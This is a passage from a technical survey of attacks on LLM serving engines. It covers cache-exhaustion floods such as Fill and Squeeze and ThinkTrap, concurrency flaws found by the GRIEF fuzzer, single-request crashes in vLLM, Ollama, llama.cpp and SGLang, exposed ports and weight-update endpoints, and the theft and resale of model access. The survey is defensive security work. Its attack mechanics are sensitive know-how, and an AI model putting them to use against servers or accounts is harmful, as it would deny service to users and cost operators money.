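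| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s / 35 ms | 0.13 s / 68 ms | 0.08 s / 38 ms |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s / 48 ms | 0.13 s / 68 ms | 0.10 s / 49 ms |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s / 114 ms | 3.46 s / 126 ms | 1.07 s / 57 ms |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s / 80 ms | 10.55 s / 164 ms | 13.29 s / 189 ms |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | 11.05 s / 194 ms | 97.83 s / 244 ms | 5.31 s / 90 ms |
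| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 s / 182 ms | 104.50 s / 159 ms | 16.08 s / 158 ms |

Fill and Squeeze multiplied TTFT by between 66 and about 800 and TPOT by between 2.3 and 5.6, compared with no attack. Each test cost the attacker less than a dollar.

In this test, methods that only lengthen replies also delayed other users when they filled the cache. Engorgio caused no preemptions on any of the three models and left TTFT almost unchanged, while LoopLLM and ExtendAttack caused between 89 and 3,414 preemptions and delayed everyone. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone did more damage than Fill and Squeeze with plain prompts. The finding that long replies barely delay other users therefore applies to servers with spare memory, and a busy server may have little.

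Most of the rise in TTFT seems to come from the blocked queue, not from preemption. On Gemma, LoopLLM caused 3,414 preemptions and an average TTFT of 3.46 seconds, whereas Fill and Squeeze with plain prompts caused 1,367 preemptions and an average TTFT of 97.83 seconds. A later experiment on Qwen3-8B, with parts of the attack switched off, also suggests this. The full attack caused 268 preemptions and an average TTFT of 12.1 seconds. Sending only the long prompts caused 854 preemptions but an average TTFT of 3.6 seconds, and sending only the short ones had no effect on TTFT.

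The averages also don't show how unevenly the waits were spread. On Qwen3-8B, plain-prompt Fill and Squeeze raised the average TTFT to 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 400 seconds and account for more than a third of that average. On Gemma, the same attack gave an average of 98 seconds and a 99th percentile of 168, so long waits must have been common.

SGLang was easier to block. Before it admits a request, it reserves cache space for up to 4,096 tokens of reply, whether or not the reply will use it, so about 44 requests for long replies fully reserve a cache of 180,000 tokens. Simple floods exploited this. On Gemma, LoopLLM raised the average TTFT to 267 seconds and Engorgio raised it to 201, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. TPOT stayed between 47 and 70 milliseconds in all the SGLang tests, so nearly all the delay came from waiting in the queue.

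More memory and shorter replies both weakened the attack. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight GPUs, an attack of the same strength no longer worked, although a richer attacker could send more. On Llama-3.1-8B, with requests capped at 8,192 tokens, Fill and Squeeze caused 27 preemptions but did not raise TTFT. The researchers argue that such a low limit would rule out much of what people now use long-context models for.

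### Why ThinkTrap stopped a server with ten prompts a minute

Li and colleagues reported that ThinkTrap, which searches for short prompts that produce very long replies, cut a server's throughput to as little as 1% of normal. This seems to contradict the finding that long replies barely delay other users. A full cache explains only part of what they measured.

The smaller machine, which had four consumer graphics cards and no serving engine, did eventually run out of memory. Replies had slowed down long before that, and they slowed down even with a cap of 256 tokens, when memory could hardly have been short. The model needs 128 KiB of cache per token, so all 100 attack prompts and their capped replies would have taken up about 3.6 GB of the four cards' 44 GB.

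Each uncapped prompt took about four minutes of computation, so the prompts arriving each minute required forty minutes of work, which was more than the machine could do. The estimate of a 6-millisecond delay assumes that the server keeps up with its traffic. No scheduler can protect other users from a fortyfold overload unless it holds back the requests that cause it.

Li and colleagues ran a second test on much stronger hardware, eight Huawei Ascend 910B accelerators with 64 GB each. The accelerators served a 70-billion-parameter model through the MindIE engine, which handled requests strictly in order of arrival. Ten hostile prompts a minute again brought the service down. A detector that stopped repetitive replies delayed the collapse only slightly, because the long replies contained too little word-for-word repetition.

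Memory may well have filled up in this test, although the published measurements cover only delay and throughput. If the cap was again 32,768 tokens, the eight cards had room for the weights and only about 30 full-length replies. At 50 milliseconds per token, each of these replies takes 27 minutes, so ten new requests a minute would mean about 270 replies in progress at once.

How the requests arrived probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues kept the number of requests fixed at 16 in their first test, so a long reply could delay the next hostile request but not add to the load. Li and colleagues sent a new prompt every six seconds whether or not the earlier ones had finished, so the work piled up until memory, places in the batch or computing time ran out. Anyone testing a server's resistance to long replies should therefore send requests at a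 steady rate, as real attackers can.

The defence that worked for Li and colleagues gave each request a turn of at most 1,024 tokens, then moved it behind the others in the queue. This kept the service running against one attacker but slowed long answers for everyone. They warn that several attackers together could still congest the queue, which is a reason to share capacity among users as well as among requests.

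### Valid requests that break the engine

An attacker can also block other users through faults in the serving engine. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, looked for faults that appear only when several valid requests overlap. They built GRIEF, a fuzzer (a program that tries many varied inputs and watches for failures). Most fuzzers vary a single input, but GRIEF varies a timed sequence of events in which clients send requests, cancel them or disconnect. It keeps the sequences that put the server under unusual pressure.

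Language models can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, so an odd reply is weak evidence of a fault. GRIEF replays each suspicious sequence and finds the first token at which the two replies differ. If the model assigned the two tokens almost equal probabilities, GRIEF treats the case as ordinary variation.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. They reported 15 flaws, although their breakdown by class adds up to 13. In that breakdown, seven flaws corrupted shared state or broke the separation between requests, four let one client slow down the others, and two crashed or froze the server. Brachfeld (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, reported that the count had reached 16 by July 2026. Developers had confirmed 10 of them, and four had CVE numbers, which identify publicly known security flaws.

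#### One client who stops eight others

Zhao and colleagues describe the most severe slowdown as a 1,361-fold increase in time to first token (TTFT). They set up eight ordinary clients on a vLLM server with an Nvidia H100 GPU and a very small model. In the baseline period, the median TTFT was 12.1 milliseconds and 3,618 requests finished. Then a single attacker sent valid requests one at a time for 47 minutes. Only 16 ordinary requests received a first token during the attack, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds, and then no more did. The server reported no error, and delays returned to normal as soon as the attacker stopped.

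The two medians give a ratio of about 1,550, so the 1,361 figure must come from a different comparison. Both figures understate the damage because they leave out requests that never received a token.

Zhao and colleagues recorded the operating system's activity and found that the cause was the system repeatedly taking the engine's main loop off the processor, not head-of-line blocking. The hostile request added ordinary CPU work to every decode step, and the GPU sat idle while the loop waited to run again. A better scheduling rule would not help, since the scheduler runs inside the stopped loop. An operator who watches only GPU memory and queue length could easily miss the cause.

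#### Wrong answers and a disputed flaw

The flaws in the largest class can change other users' answers. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B school maths problems while running a second request timed to trigger a suspected flaw in vLLM's cache. On one problem, the model gave the correct answer, 87, every time the request ran alone. With the trigger request present, it answered 63 in all ten trials, in fluent prose and with no error message. They concluded that the victim's request had reused stale cache contents from another request.

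This conclusion is now in doubt. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the public record of the flaw, has labelled it "disputed" since at least August, with a note that the proposed patch did not fix the problem. The record quotes an outside explanation that involves no fault. vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, and different groupings can use GPU routines that round numbers slightly differently. A tiny difference can change one token and everything after it. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, still marked the flaw as disputed in late October.

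Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against the rounding explanation. Answers stayed correct when an ordinary request ran alongside, and their replay check is meant to exclude near-ties between tokens. But another of their findings fits rounding at least as well as contamination. When they replaced the text of the trigger request with two unrelated texts, the wrong answers stayed identical to the last bit. If stale contents from the trigger request were leaking into the answer, different contents would probably have changed it. vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of how requests are grouped, and repeating the experiment with it switched on would directly test the rounding explanation.

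The same result suggests that an attacker could not use this flaw to choose which wrong answer the victim received or to read the victim's text. Brachfeld reports that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session, which would be a more serious failure, but the paper's detailed experiments do not demonstrate this. The dispute concerns one CVE, and the developers confirmed all seven flaws in the class.

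#### Crashes from a combination of requests

GRIEF found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes. The server was running a base model with several adapters, and the crash needed a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, requests for different adapters and a burst of arrivals, all at once. SGLang accepts each condition separately, but together they caused the scheduler's list of active adapters to differ from the set in memory, and a safety check then shut down the server. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the server's log showed mostly normal activity until then. Replaying the recorded sequence of requests crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

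NVD's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a similar fault in versions of vLLM before 0.24.0. It involves speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. A mix of valid requests could produce a token number just outside the model's vocabulary, which the engine turned into −1 and wrote back into its records. Checking each request on arrival cannot stop crashes of this kind, because each one is valid on its own, so operators have to install the corrected version.

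### Skip-ahead admission

The most direct remedy for head-of-line blocking is to let the scheduler skip a request that does not fit and admit a smaller one behind it. In the earlier example, with 100 free blocks and a first request that needs 188, ten of the short requests would start immediately. Wang and colleagues suggest this change but have not tested it.

Skip-ahead admission should remove much of the rise in TTFT, which is the larger part of the damage from Fill and Squeeze. It would help TPOT less, because requests already in the batch would still compete for memory bandwidth and a nearly full cache would still lead to preemptions. It also doesn't free any memory, so if the attacker's replies hold every block, even the shortest request has to wait.

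The change also creates a new way to delay users with long documents. The request for 188 blocks can start only when that many are free at the same time, and a steady supply of short requests, which an attacker could send deliberately, could take each block as it becomes available. An engine could limit how often it passes over the same request, but once a request reached the limit, it would again block the queue behind it.

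Wang and colleagues also propose that, when memory runs out, vLLM should preempt the request that holds the most memory instead of the newest one. The attacker's own long replies would then often be preempted first. Ordinary users with long requests would also lose their work more often, and the server would have more to recompute each time. Neither change would have helped the eight clients in the GRIEF experiment, whose requests were waiting for a loop that was not running.

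## Single requests that crash a server, and the validation that stops them

The crashes that GRIEF found needed several requests with the right timing, but many flaws in serving engines let a single request crash the server. In most of these, the request contains or implies a number, such as how many answers to write or how long a recording lasts, and the server allocates memory or does work in proportion to that number before it applies any limit. Asking for a billion answers instead of one adds only nine digits to the request.

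Most of these flaws exhaust host memory or stall the API server and have little to do with the accelerator. When host memory runs out, the operating system kills a process to free some, and the engine is a likely choice because it uses so much. Every request in progress is then lost, and the engine has to reload its weights before it can answer new ones.

### Counts and lengths without a maximum

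A client can use vLLM's n field to request several alternative answers to one prompt. For years vLLM checked that n was at least 1 but set no maximum. According to OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528*, the record of CVE-2026-34756, the engine copied the request once for every answer, before anything reached the scheduler's queue. With n in the millions, the copies filled memory at gigabytes per second until the operating system killed the server.

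The server stopped responding before it crashed. vLLM's API server handles all connections on one thread, in an event loop that switches to another connection whenever the current one has to wait. The copying kept that thread busy, so the server couldn't reply to other users or to the health checks that hosting systems use to see whether it is running.

vLLM now rejects any request whose n exceeds a limit, which is 16,384 by default. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, suggests 64 or 128 for a public server. The default prevents the crash but still permits an enormous amount of work. If each answer can reach 40,960 tokens, the maximum for Qwen3-8B, a single request could produce about 670 million tokens, worth about $1,000 at $1.50 per million. With n limited to 64, the worst case is 2.6 million tokens, or about $4.

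vLLM also had no effective limit on the size of HTTP headers, the lines of information sent before a web request's content. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2021* (2026) gives the example of a 5.8-billion-character header, which the server tried to read into memory whole (CVE-2025-48956). The attacker must send every byte, so the attack has no amplification, but sending 5.8 GB takes only about 46 seconds over a gigabit connection. vLLM added a limit, and users of older versions can enforce one with a proxy, a separate server that receives requests first.

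### Small files that become large ones

A decompression bomb is a small file that expands to an enormous size when a program decodes it. vLLM's transcription endpoint accepted audio files of up to 25 MB but checked only their compressed size (CVE-2026-54233). At a very low quality of 6 kilobits per second, a file of that size holds about 8.7 hours of sound. Its decoded size is

decoded bytes = seconds × samples per second × channels × 4

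because vLLM stores each sample as a 4-byte number. At 48,000 samples per second and one channel, 8.7 hours comes to about 6 billion bytes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026) puts the expansion at 232 times the size of the upload. vLLM then joined the decoded pieces into a second array while the first copy was still in memory, and the peak reached about 14.9 GB. A 30-second limit on clips did exist, but vLLM applied it only after decoding the whole file.

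Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) lists version 0.23.1rc0, a release candidate, as the first with the fix. vLLM now limits decoded audio to ten minutes and 256 MiB. The byte limit is needed because a decoder calculates duration by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate, which the client writes into the file. If the stated rate is 60 times the true one, ten hours of sound appear to last ten minutes. An earlier version of vLLM's guide listed only the time limit. The byte limit still allows ten minutes of stereo sound at 48,000 samples per second, which takes 230 million bytes.

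Even the check on compressed size came too late. OSV's *GHSA-v82g-2437-67m2* (2026), the record of CVE-2026-55646, describes how the speech endpoints read an entire upload into memory before comparing its size with the 25 MB limit. The person who reported the flaw found it by inspecting the code and did not try to crash a server, but the order of operations leaves little doubt that a large enough upload could do so. The proposed fix is to check the declared size first, then read at most one byte past the limit, which is enough to show that a file is too large.

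vLLM did not limit the number of frames in a video (CVE-2026-5497). A client can send a video as a list of JPEG images in one text field, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2302* (2026) describes how the server decoded every image. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes 6.2 MB once decoded, at three bytes per pixel, no matter how small its JPEG is, so a thousand frames take 6.2 GB. vLLM's limit on the size of a single image, about 179 million pixels, would not prevent this because every frame can be far below it, so the server also has to limit the number of frames.

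Some servers let clients send embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text or images internally. A client may send them as a sparse tensor, which contains only the non-zero numbers, their positions and the shape of the full array. A few hundred bytes can therefore declare an array of hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM now calculates the full size from the declared shape and rejects anything over 2 GiB before expanding it. Servers also need to check the positions, because NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) covers versions in which negative or out-of-range positions could crash the server.

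### Text and settings that change the server's work

Before a conversation reaches a chat model, the engine runs it through a chat template, which arranges the messages in the format used in the model's training. Clients can supply extra arguments for the template. vLLM passed these arguments to one of its own functions without checking their names, so a client could also override that function's options (CVE-2025-62426). One such option made the function tokenize the text itself, on the event loop, so a long enough input blocked all other requests until tokenization finished.

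OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) describes two remedies. vLLM could fix the option's value permanently, or keep the client's arguments separate and use only those that match the template. The second is more general because it also covers options that nobody has thought to abuse yet. vLLM similarly rejects client settings for loading or resizing images, audio and video unless the operator has declared all clients trustworthy.

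Ordinary message text can also make the inference engine fail. In a model that accepts images, special placeholder tokens mark where an image belongs. If a user typed the text of those placeholders without attaching an image, vLLM treated it as real control tokens (CVE-2026-44222). The engine then looked for image dimensions in an empty list and failed.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026) describes a test on a small Qwen vision model where the request ended in a server error. In some deployments, however, the worker process exited, and capacity stayed reduced until someone restarted it. Later versions include the fix, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026). An engine can guard against this whole class of attack by tokenizing user text in a mode that cannot produce control tokens. As a second safeguard, it can check that the number of placeholders equals the number of attached images.

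### Output formats that take too long to compile

Clients specify a fixed output format with a JSON schema (a description of the fields a data record must contain) or a regular expression (a compact pattern for text). vLLM compiled these into a grammar with no time limit, so one hostile regular expression could hang a worker indefinitely, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026).

Compilation can take so long because a compiler may have to turn a pattern into a table of states. A pattern with k positions can need up to 2^k states, which is more than a billion for 30 positions. Of the two libraries involved, xgrammar had no check. Outlines rejected certain advanced constructs but did not estimate a pattern's complexity, so nested repetitions got through.

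Such patterns can be short, so a length limit would not have stopped them. It would have helped against an older flaw in xgrammar, which processed grammars of more than 100,000 characters extremely slowly, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025). A malformed description can also do damage without taking long to process. In OSV's *GHSA-6qc9-v4r8-22xg*, an invalid JSON schema caused an error in a background thread of vLLM, which crashed the server.

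### Similar flaws in Ollama, llama.cpp and SGLang

Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, had a flaw much like the one with sparse tensors. Its model files include the length of each text string and list they contain, and Ollama allocated memory for that length without checking it against the size of the file. VulnCheck's *Ollama Remote Denial of Service via Attacker-Controlled Allocation in GGUF Metadata Parser* (2026) reports that a file under 1 KB could crash the whole server, because Ollama's general error handler cannot catch this kind of failure. In late July 2026 the record listed no corrected version. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had found no attacks using the flaw but judged that attackers could automate such attacks.

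llama.cpp, the open-source engine for running models on ordinary computers, failed to check two settings for negative numbers. One is the number of results to return from its reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by relevance. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-52132*, a negative value there caused a memory allocation to fail, probably because the program read it as an enormous positive number. The record mentions an error reply and not a crash, so its severity score of 7.5 out of 10 looks high. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes a more dangerous flaw in the other setting, the number of old tokens to discard. A negative value made llama.cpp write outside its allotted memory once the context was full. This could crash the process, and the score of 8.8 reflects a risk to data as well as availability.

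SGLang still had an open flaw in October 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026) places it in a function that records how a mixture-of-experts model distributes its work among its parts, only some of which process each token. The flaw affects versions up to 0.5.19, an exploit is public, and the proposed fix had not yet been accepted. The obvious temporary measure is to block public access to the function's endpoint, which serves operators, not customers.

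### Which flaws needed a login

In official vulnerability records, the written description and the severity score often conflict about whether an attacker needs a login. One component of the score is the access an attacker must already have.

| Flaw | Login needed, by the description | Login needed, by the score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, oversized header | No | No | 0.10.1.1 |
| vLLM, template arguments | Yes | Yes | 0.11.1 |
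| vLLM, number of answers | No | Yes | 0.19.0 |
| vLLM, video frames | No | No | 0.19.0 |
| vLLM, typed control tokens | No | Yes | 0.20.0 |
| vLLM, decoded audio | No | Yes | 0.23.1rc0 |
| vLLM, late check on uploads | Only if the server requires a key | Yes | 0.24.0 |
| vLLM, regular expressions | Not stated | No | 0.24.0 |
| Ollama, model file | Not stated | No | None named |
| SGLang, distribution recording | Not stated | No | Fix pending |

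Much of the disagreement probably arises because vLLM's API key is optional. Anyone who can reach a server without a key can send these requests, while a server with one requires attackers to have their own key or a stolen one. The decoded-audio flaw scores 6.5 (medium) and the oversized-header flaw 7.5 (high) only because the first score assumes the attacker must log in. An operator who runs vLLM without a key should treat the medium scores in this table as high.

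An API key could not have stopped the oversized header, because the server has to read the headers to find the key. The login requirement for the template-argument flaw is also weaker than it looks. The flaw affected two endpoints, and vLLM's current guide lists one of them, the endpoint that converts text to tokens, among those that a key does not protect.

### Checking a request in order of cost

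Each check uses some resources, so those that use the least should run first. A proxy can limit the size of headers and request bodies before a request reaches the engine. This protects engine versions that apply their own limits too late, and it caps how many video frames one request can hold.

Next, the server should check every field for a minimum, a maximum and a permitted set of names. Some fields also need a joint limit, because their effects multiply. The total number of tokens that a request can require is

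worst-case tokens = prompt tokens + n × output cap

If a server allows up to 64 answers per request and up to 32,768 output tokens per answer, a single request can generate 2.1 million output tokens. An operator who wants to accept 64 short answers or one long one, but not 64 long ones, has to limit the product of the two numbers.

Requests that contain a web address need limits on the download. vLLM stops after 256 MB, counting the bytes as they arrive instead of relying on the size the other server reports. It can also restrict downloads to a list of approved domains. Without such a list, a client could direct the server to addresses inside the operator's network, or to a site that responds very slowly and keeps a connection open. The guide also recommends turning off redirects, because an approved site might forward the request elsewhere.

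A decoder for compressed media should count its output as it works and stop at the limit. Operators have to multiply each limit by the number of requests that can arrive together. A hundred simultaneous audio files at 256 MiB each would take 25 GiB, so a server with 64 GB of host memory might need a lower limit or a cap on simultaneous decoding.

Counting prompt tokens before a request joins the queue lets the server reject prompts that could never fit. But counting the tokens in a very long text can itself block the event loop, so the server can check the text's length first. If the longest token in a model's vocabulary is 128 bytes, a prompt of 40,960 tokens can't be longer than 40,960 × 128 bytes, or about 5.2 MB. The server can reject anything longer without counting its tokens and count the rest on a separate thread.

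Compiling an output format requires a time limit, because the amount of computation is hard to predict from the format's text. The compiler should run in a separate process that the server can kill. If the server only stops waiting for a thread, the compilation continues to occupy a processor.

### Requests that pass every check

Validation checks the request, but a language model does much of its computation while generating the answer. ThinkTrap's prompts contained no invalid values and would pass all of these checks. If the server rejected requests based on the most computation they could require, it would turn away many ordinary questions with short answers.

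Lower limits reduce the worst case but also exclude legitimate long requests. Time limits can fail against requests that stay within them. For example, if a server has four compiler processes and stops each compilation after two seconds, an attacker who sends two difficult patterns per second can keep all four busy without any compilation exceeding the limit.

Validation also checks each request separately, so it can't detect a dangerous combination of valid requests, like those GRIEF found. It can't detect a customer who sends thousands of acceptable requests either. That problem calls for limits on each customer's total use.

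## Authentication and stolen access

Authentication establishes who sent a request before the server acts on it. Each request then belongs to an account, which the operator can limit, bill or close. Without authentication, the operator can tell senders apart only by network address. The Sociable, a technology news site, points out that limiting requests per address fails against an attacker who uses many addresses and penalizes people who share one, such as coworkers in an office.

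Authorization is a separate check that determines what an identified caller may do. Attackers with valid but low-privilege keys have taken over several systems because the software skipped this check.

### What a thief gains from each kind of credential

The simplest credential is a static API key, a long random string that the client sends with every request. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* describes such a key as basic protection for a vLLM server and suggests also encrypting the connection. Without encryption, anyone along the route can copy the key from a request.

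An identity service checks the client's login and then issues a short-lived token. The token is a signed statement of who the client is, what it may do and when the token expires, often within an hour. The endpoint checks the signature and the expiry time.

Workload identity does the same for programs without requiring them to store a password. The cloud platform that runs a program gives it proof of its identity, and the program exchanges that proof for a short-lived token.

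TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally requires only the server to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also proves its identity by signing part of the opening exchange with a private key that it never sends.

| Credential | What a thief must obtain | What the thief gains | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | A copy of the key, from code, a log or a request | Use from any machine | The owner revokes the key |
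| Short-lived token | A copy of the token | Use from any machine until it expires | Expiry |
| Workload identity | Control of the running program | New tokens for as long as that control lasts | The owner removes the intruder and the last token expires |
| Mutual TLS | The private key, or control of the machine that holds it | Use from any machine with a copied key, otherwise only from that machine | The certificate expires or the owner revokes it |

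A short lifetime helps only if the thief cannot renew the token. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker had a long-term key to a company's cloud account, but the account could not yet use the AI models. The attacker used the key to obtain temporary credentials, gain higher permissions and complete the steps for model access. They then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's throttling took effect.

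### Servers left open

Many operators who run their own models never set a credential, so there is none to steal. Ollama listens by default on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so other machines cannot connect. Changing one setting opens it to the network. Ollama has no built-in authentication (The Hacker News, *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak*, 2026), so anyone who can reach an open server can use it.

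People who gain unauthorized access may get private data as well as free answers. A flaw in Ollama let a stranger read the memory of an exposed server, including API keys and other users' conversations. The Hacker News estimates that it affected over 300,000 servers. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, but any already leaked keys would keep working until their owners replaced them.

vLLM's optional key is unset by default, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, and setting one protects only part of the server. According to vLLM's security guide, the key covers paths that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. Other paths on the same server stay open:

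| Path | What it does | Needs the key |
|---|---|---|
| /v1/chat/completions | Answers a chat request | Yes |
| /v1/load_lora_adapter | Loads an adapter, if the operator has enabled this | Yes |
| /invocations | Runs the same model functions as the /v1 paths | No |
| /pause | Stops generation for everyone | No |
| /abort_requests | Discards requests in progress | No |
| /update_weights | Replaces the model's weights | No |

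An attacker who finds /invocations can use the model for free on a server whose owner believes it requires a key. The /update_weights path lets a training program send new weights to a running engine, so an outsider who could use it could change the model without touching its files.

The key also gives customers and administrators the same access. If the operator has enabled adapter loading, any customer with the key can change the model's behaviour. vLLM recommends a proxy that forwards only requests to approved paths. A list of approved paths is safer than a list of blocked ones, because a new version or plugin may add paths that the operator doesn't know about.

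#### The scanners of January 2026

Attackers find open servers by sending them questions. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up decoy Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* traces 80,469 of them to two addresses. Starting on 28 December, those addresses tried more than 73 model endpoints in eleven days. The attackers were looking for misconfigured proxies that would pass requests on to commercial models at the owner's expense.

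The scanners used test prompts harmless enough to avoid attention, sending "hi" 32,716 times and asking how many states the United States has 27,778 times. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise told IT Brew that the question about states also helps to tell models apart, because they handle it differently. Didier Stevens, a volunteer incident handler at the cybersecurity training organization SANS Institute, saw the same question in many requests. He concluded that the senders wanted to find open models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them".

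Two machines produced 88% of GreyNoise's sessions, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. GreyNoise judged the operators to be professionals because both addresses had a record of exploiting other software flaws. Decoys also record only attempts, not how many real servers the scanners found.

### Ports that customers never use

The machines in a large deployment exchange data through additional ports. Developers often leave these without authentication because they expect only the operator's machines to reach them. According to vLLM's documentation, all traffic between its nodes is insecure by default. Part of that traffic runs through PyTorch, the software library that coordinates the GPUs. PyTorch accepts connections from anywhere and omits authorization for speed.

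LMCache, an open-source program that stores cached data for engines such as vLLM, had a serious flaw of this kind, which the security company JFrog disclosed on 7 October 2026 as CVE-2026-105192. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that LMCache can run as a separate server, which receives messages from the engine's worker processes through a port with no authentication. LMCache unpacked one type of message with pickle, a Python data format that can run code when unpacked. It unpacked the message before checking its type, so a single message could run the sender's commands. In the official container images, those commands ran as root, the account with full rights.

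By default, only programs on the same machine could connect. But LMCache's example configuration for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, opened the port on every network interface, so operators who copied it exposed their servers to other machines. JFrog rated the severity 9.8 out of 10 for servers exposed this way.

The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.5.6, which OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) recorded on 16 October. They replaced pickle with a format that accepts only listed data types, restricted the example configuration to the local machine and stopped running the containers as root. None of the changes OffSeq lists adds a login to the port, so a machine that can connect may still be able to read or change cached data, though it should no longer be able to run code this way. The day before the disclosure, a GitHub user had alleged that outsiders could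 reach different customers' cached data without logging in, but LMCache's maintainers had not confirmed this.

A firewall reduces the risk, but every machine it lets through can still attack the port. The attack may also start inside the firewall. vLLM's optional demonstration tool runs Python code written by the model in a container that has network access by default. vLLM's guide warns that hostile text could influence this code, which might then attack internal services. Mutual TLS suits these connections well because the operator controls both ends and can issue a certificate to each machine.

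Other inference engines had already combined pickle with an unauthenticated port, as LMCache did. In The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025), Oligo Security reports this flaw in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and other engines. In at least a few cases, the flaw spread when developers copied code from one project to another.

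A server that does not use pickle can still be attacked through an open port. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a flaw from November in the optional llama.cpp component that divides a model among several machines. The component has no authentication, and its check on where to write data skipped empty arrays. An attacker could use an empty array to write to memory outside the permitted area, crash the server and possibly run code. The project's documentation had warned operators not to run the component on an open network.

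### Theft and resale

People who find or steal access often sell it. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security traced one such business using decoy servers, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Scanners listed open Ollama, vLLM and tool servers. A second set of machines tested the servers, on average two to eight hours after public scanning, by trying placeholder keys and judging the quality of the answers. A marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, advertising on Discord and Telegram.

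The evidence linking the scanners to the shop is mainly timing and shared infrastructure, so the link is plausible but not certain. The session count also includes a separate group of attackers looking for tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, which produced 60% of the traffic by late January. Pillar's blocklist includes one of the two addresses that GreyNoise identified, which suggests that the companies were partly watching the same machines.

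A stolen cloud account can give access to the most expensive commercial models, whereas an open server offers only the model its owner runs. Security researchers call this theft LLMjacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google, 2 November 2026) describes several cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in 2026 in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organizations before they cut off the thieves.

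Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one of the largest losses. A thief who supplied keys to a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a call, far more than a short chat reply would cost, so Jet Night's customers were probably running long jobs on expensive models. The bill grew by about $2,000 a minute, so even a stolen token that expired after an hour would still have cost the victim around $120,000.

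Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a similar legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google infers that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. The victim lost about as much in those eight hours as 16,000 monthly Jet Night subscriptions would cost. Resellers have little reason to limit token use, because the owners of the stolen keys pay for it.

In the thefts Mandiant described, attackers usually got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key (a key that belongs to a program), a GitHub access token or an active session. One group collected API keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. Another group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, set up a fake sign-up page for a community of model users. Visitors pasted in data that contained an active access token, which let the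 group into their accounts without a password or second login step.

Attackers also use malware to steal access. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, a Japanese article on an earlier Google report, describes password-stealing programs that now also read the settings files of AI tools on developers' computers. These files often contain API keys in plain text. The average black-market price of an AI account more than doubled in 2026.

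Revoking a stolen key does not always end a theft. Some of the intruders Mandiant described had created extra accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. Companies that use no AI are also at risk, because thieves can turn on AI services that were switched off, as they did in several cases.

### When a thief can change the limits

Usage limits protect an account only if an intruder cannot raise them. In 2023, an attacker used a leaked administrator token to change Sourcegraph's usage limits, and the service enforced the new values.

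Mandiant's cases include two other ways attackers got around limits. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts to avoid limits on request rates. Another, according to ITmedia, broke in with a GitHub token that a developer had exposed by mistake, used the cloud provider's quota management system to apply for more GPUs, and then ran several large machines at the victim's expense. An ordinary key should therefore not have permission to create accounts, switch on services or change quotas.

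Many companies route their model requests through a gateway, a program that holds the company's keys to commercial providers and gives each employee a separate key with its own permissions and limits. This makes limits easy to enforce, but a break-in at the gateway exposes every provider key. In one Mandiant case, the attacker used a flaw in the open-source gateway LiteLLM to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

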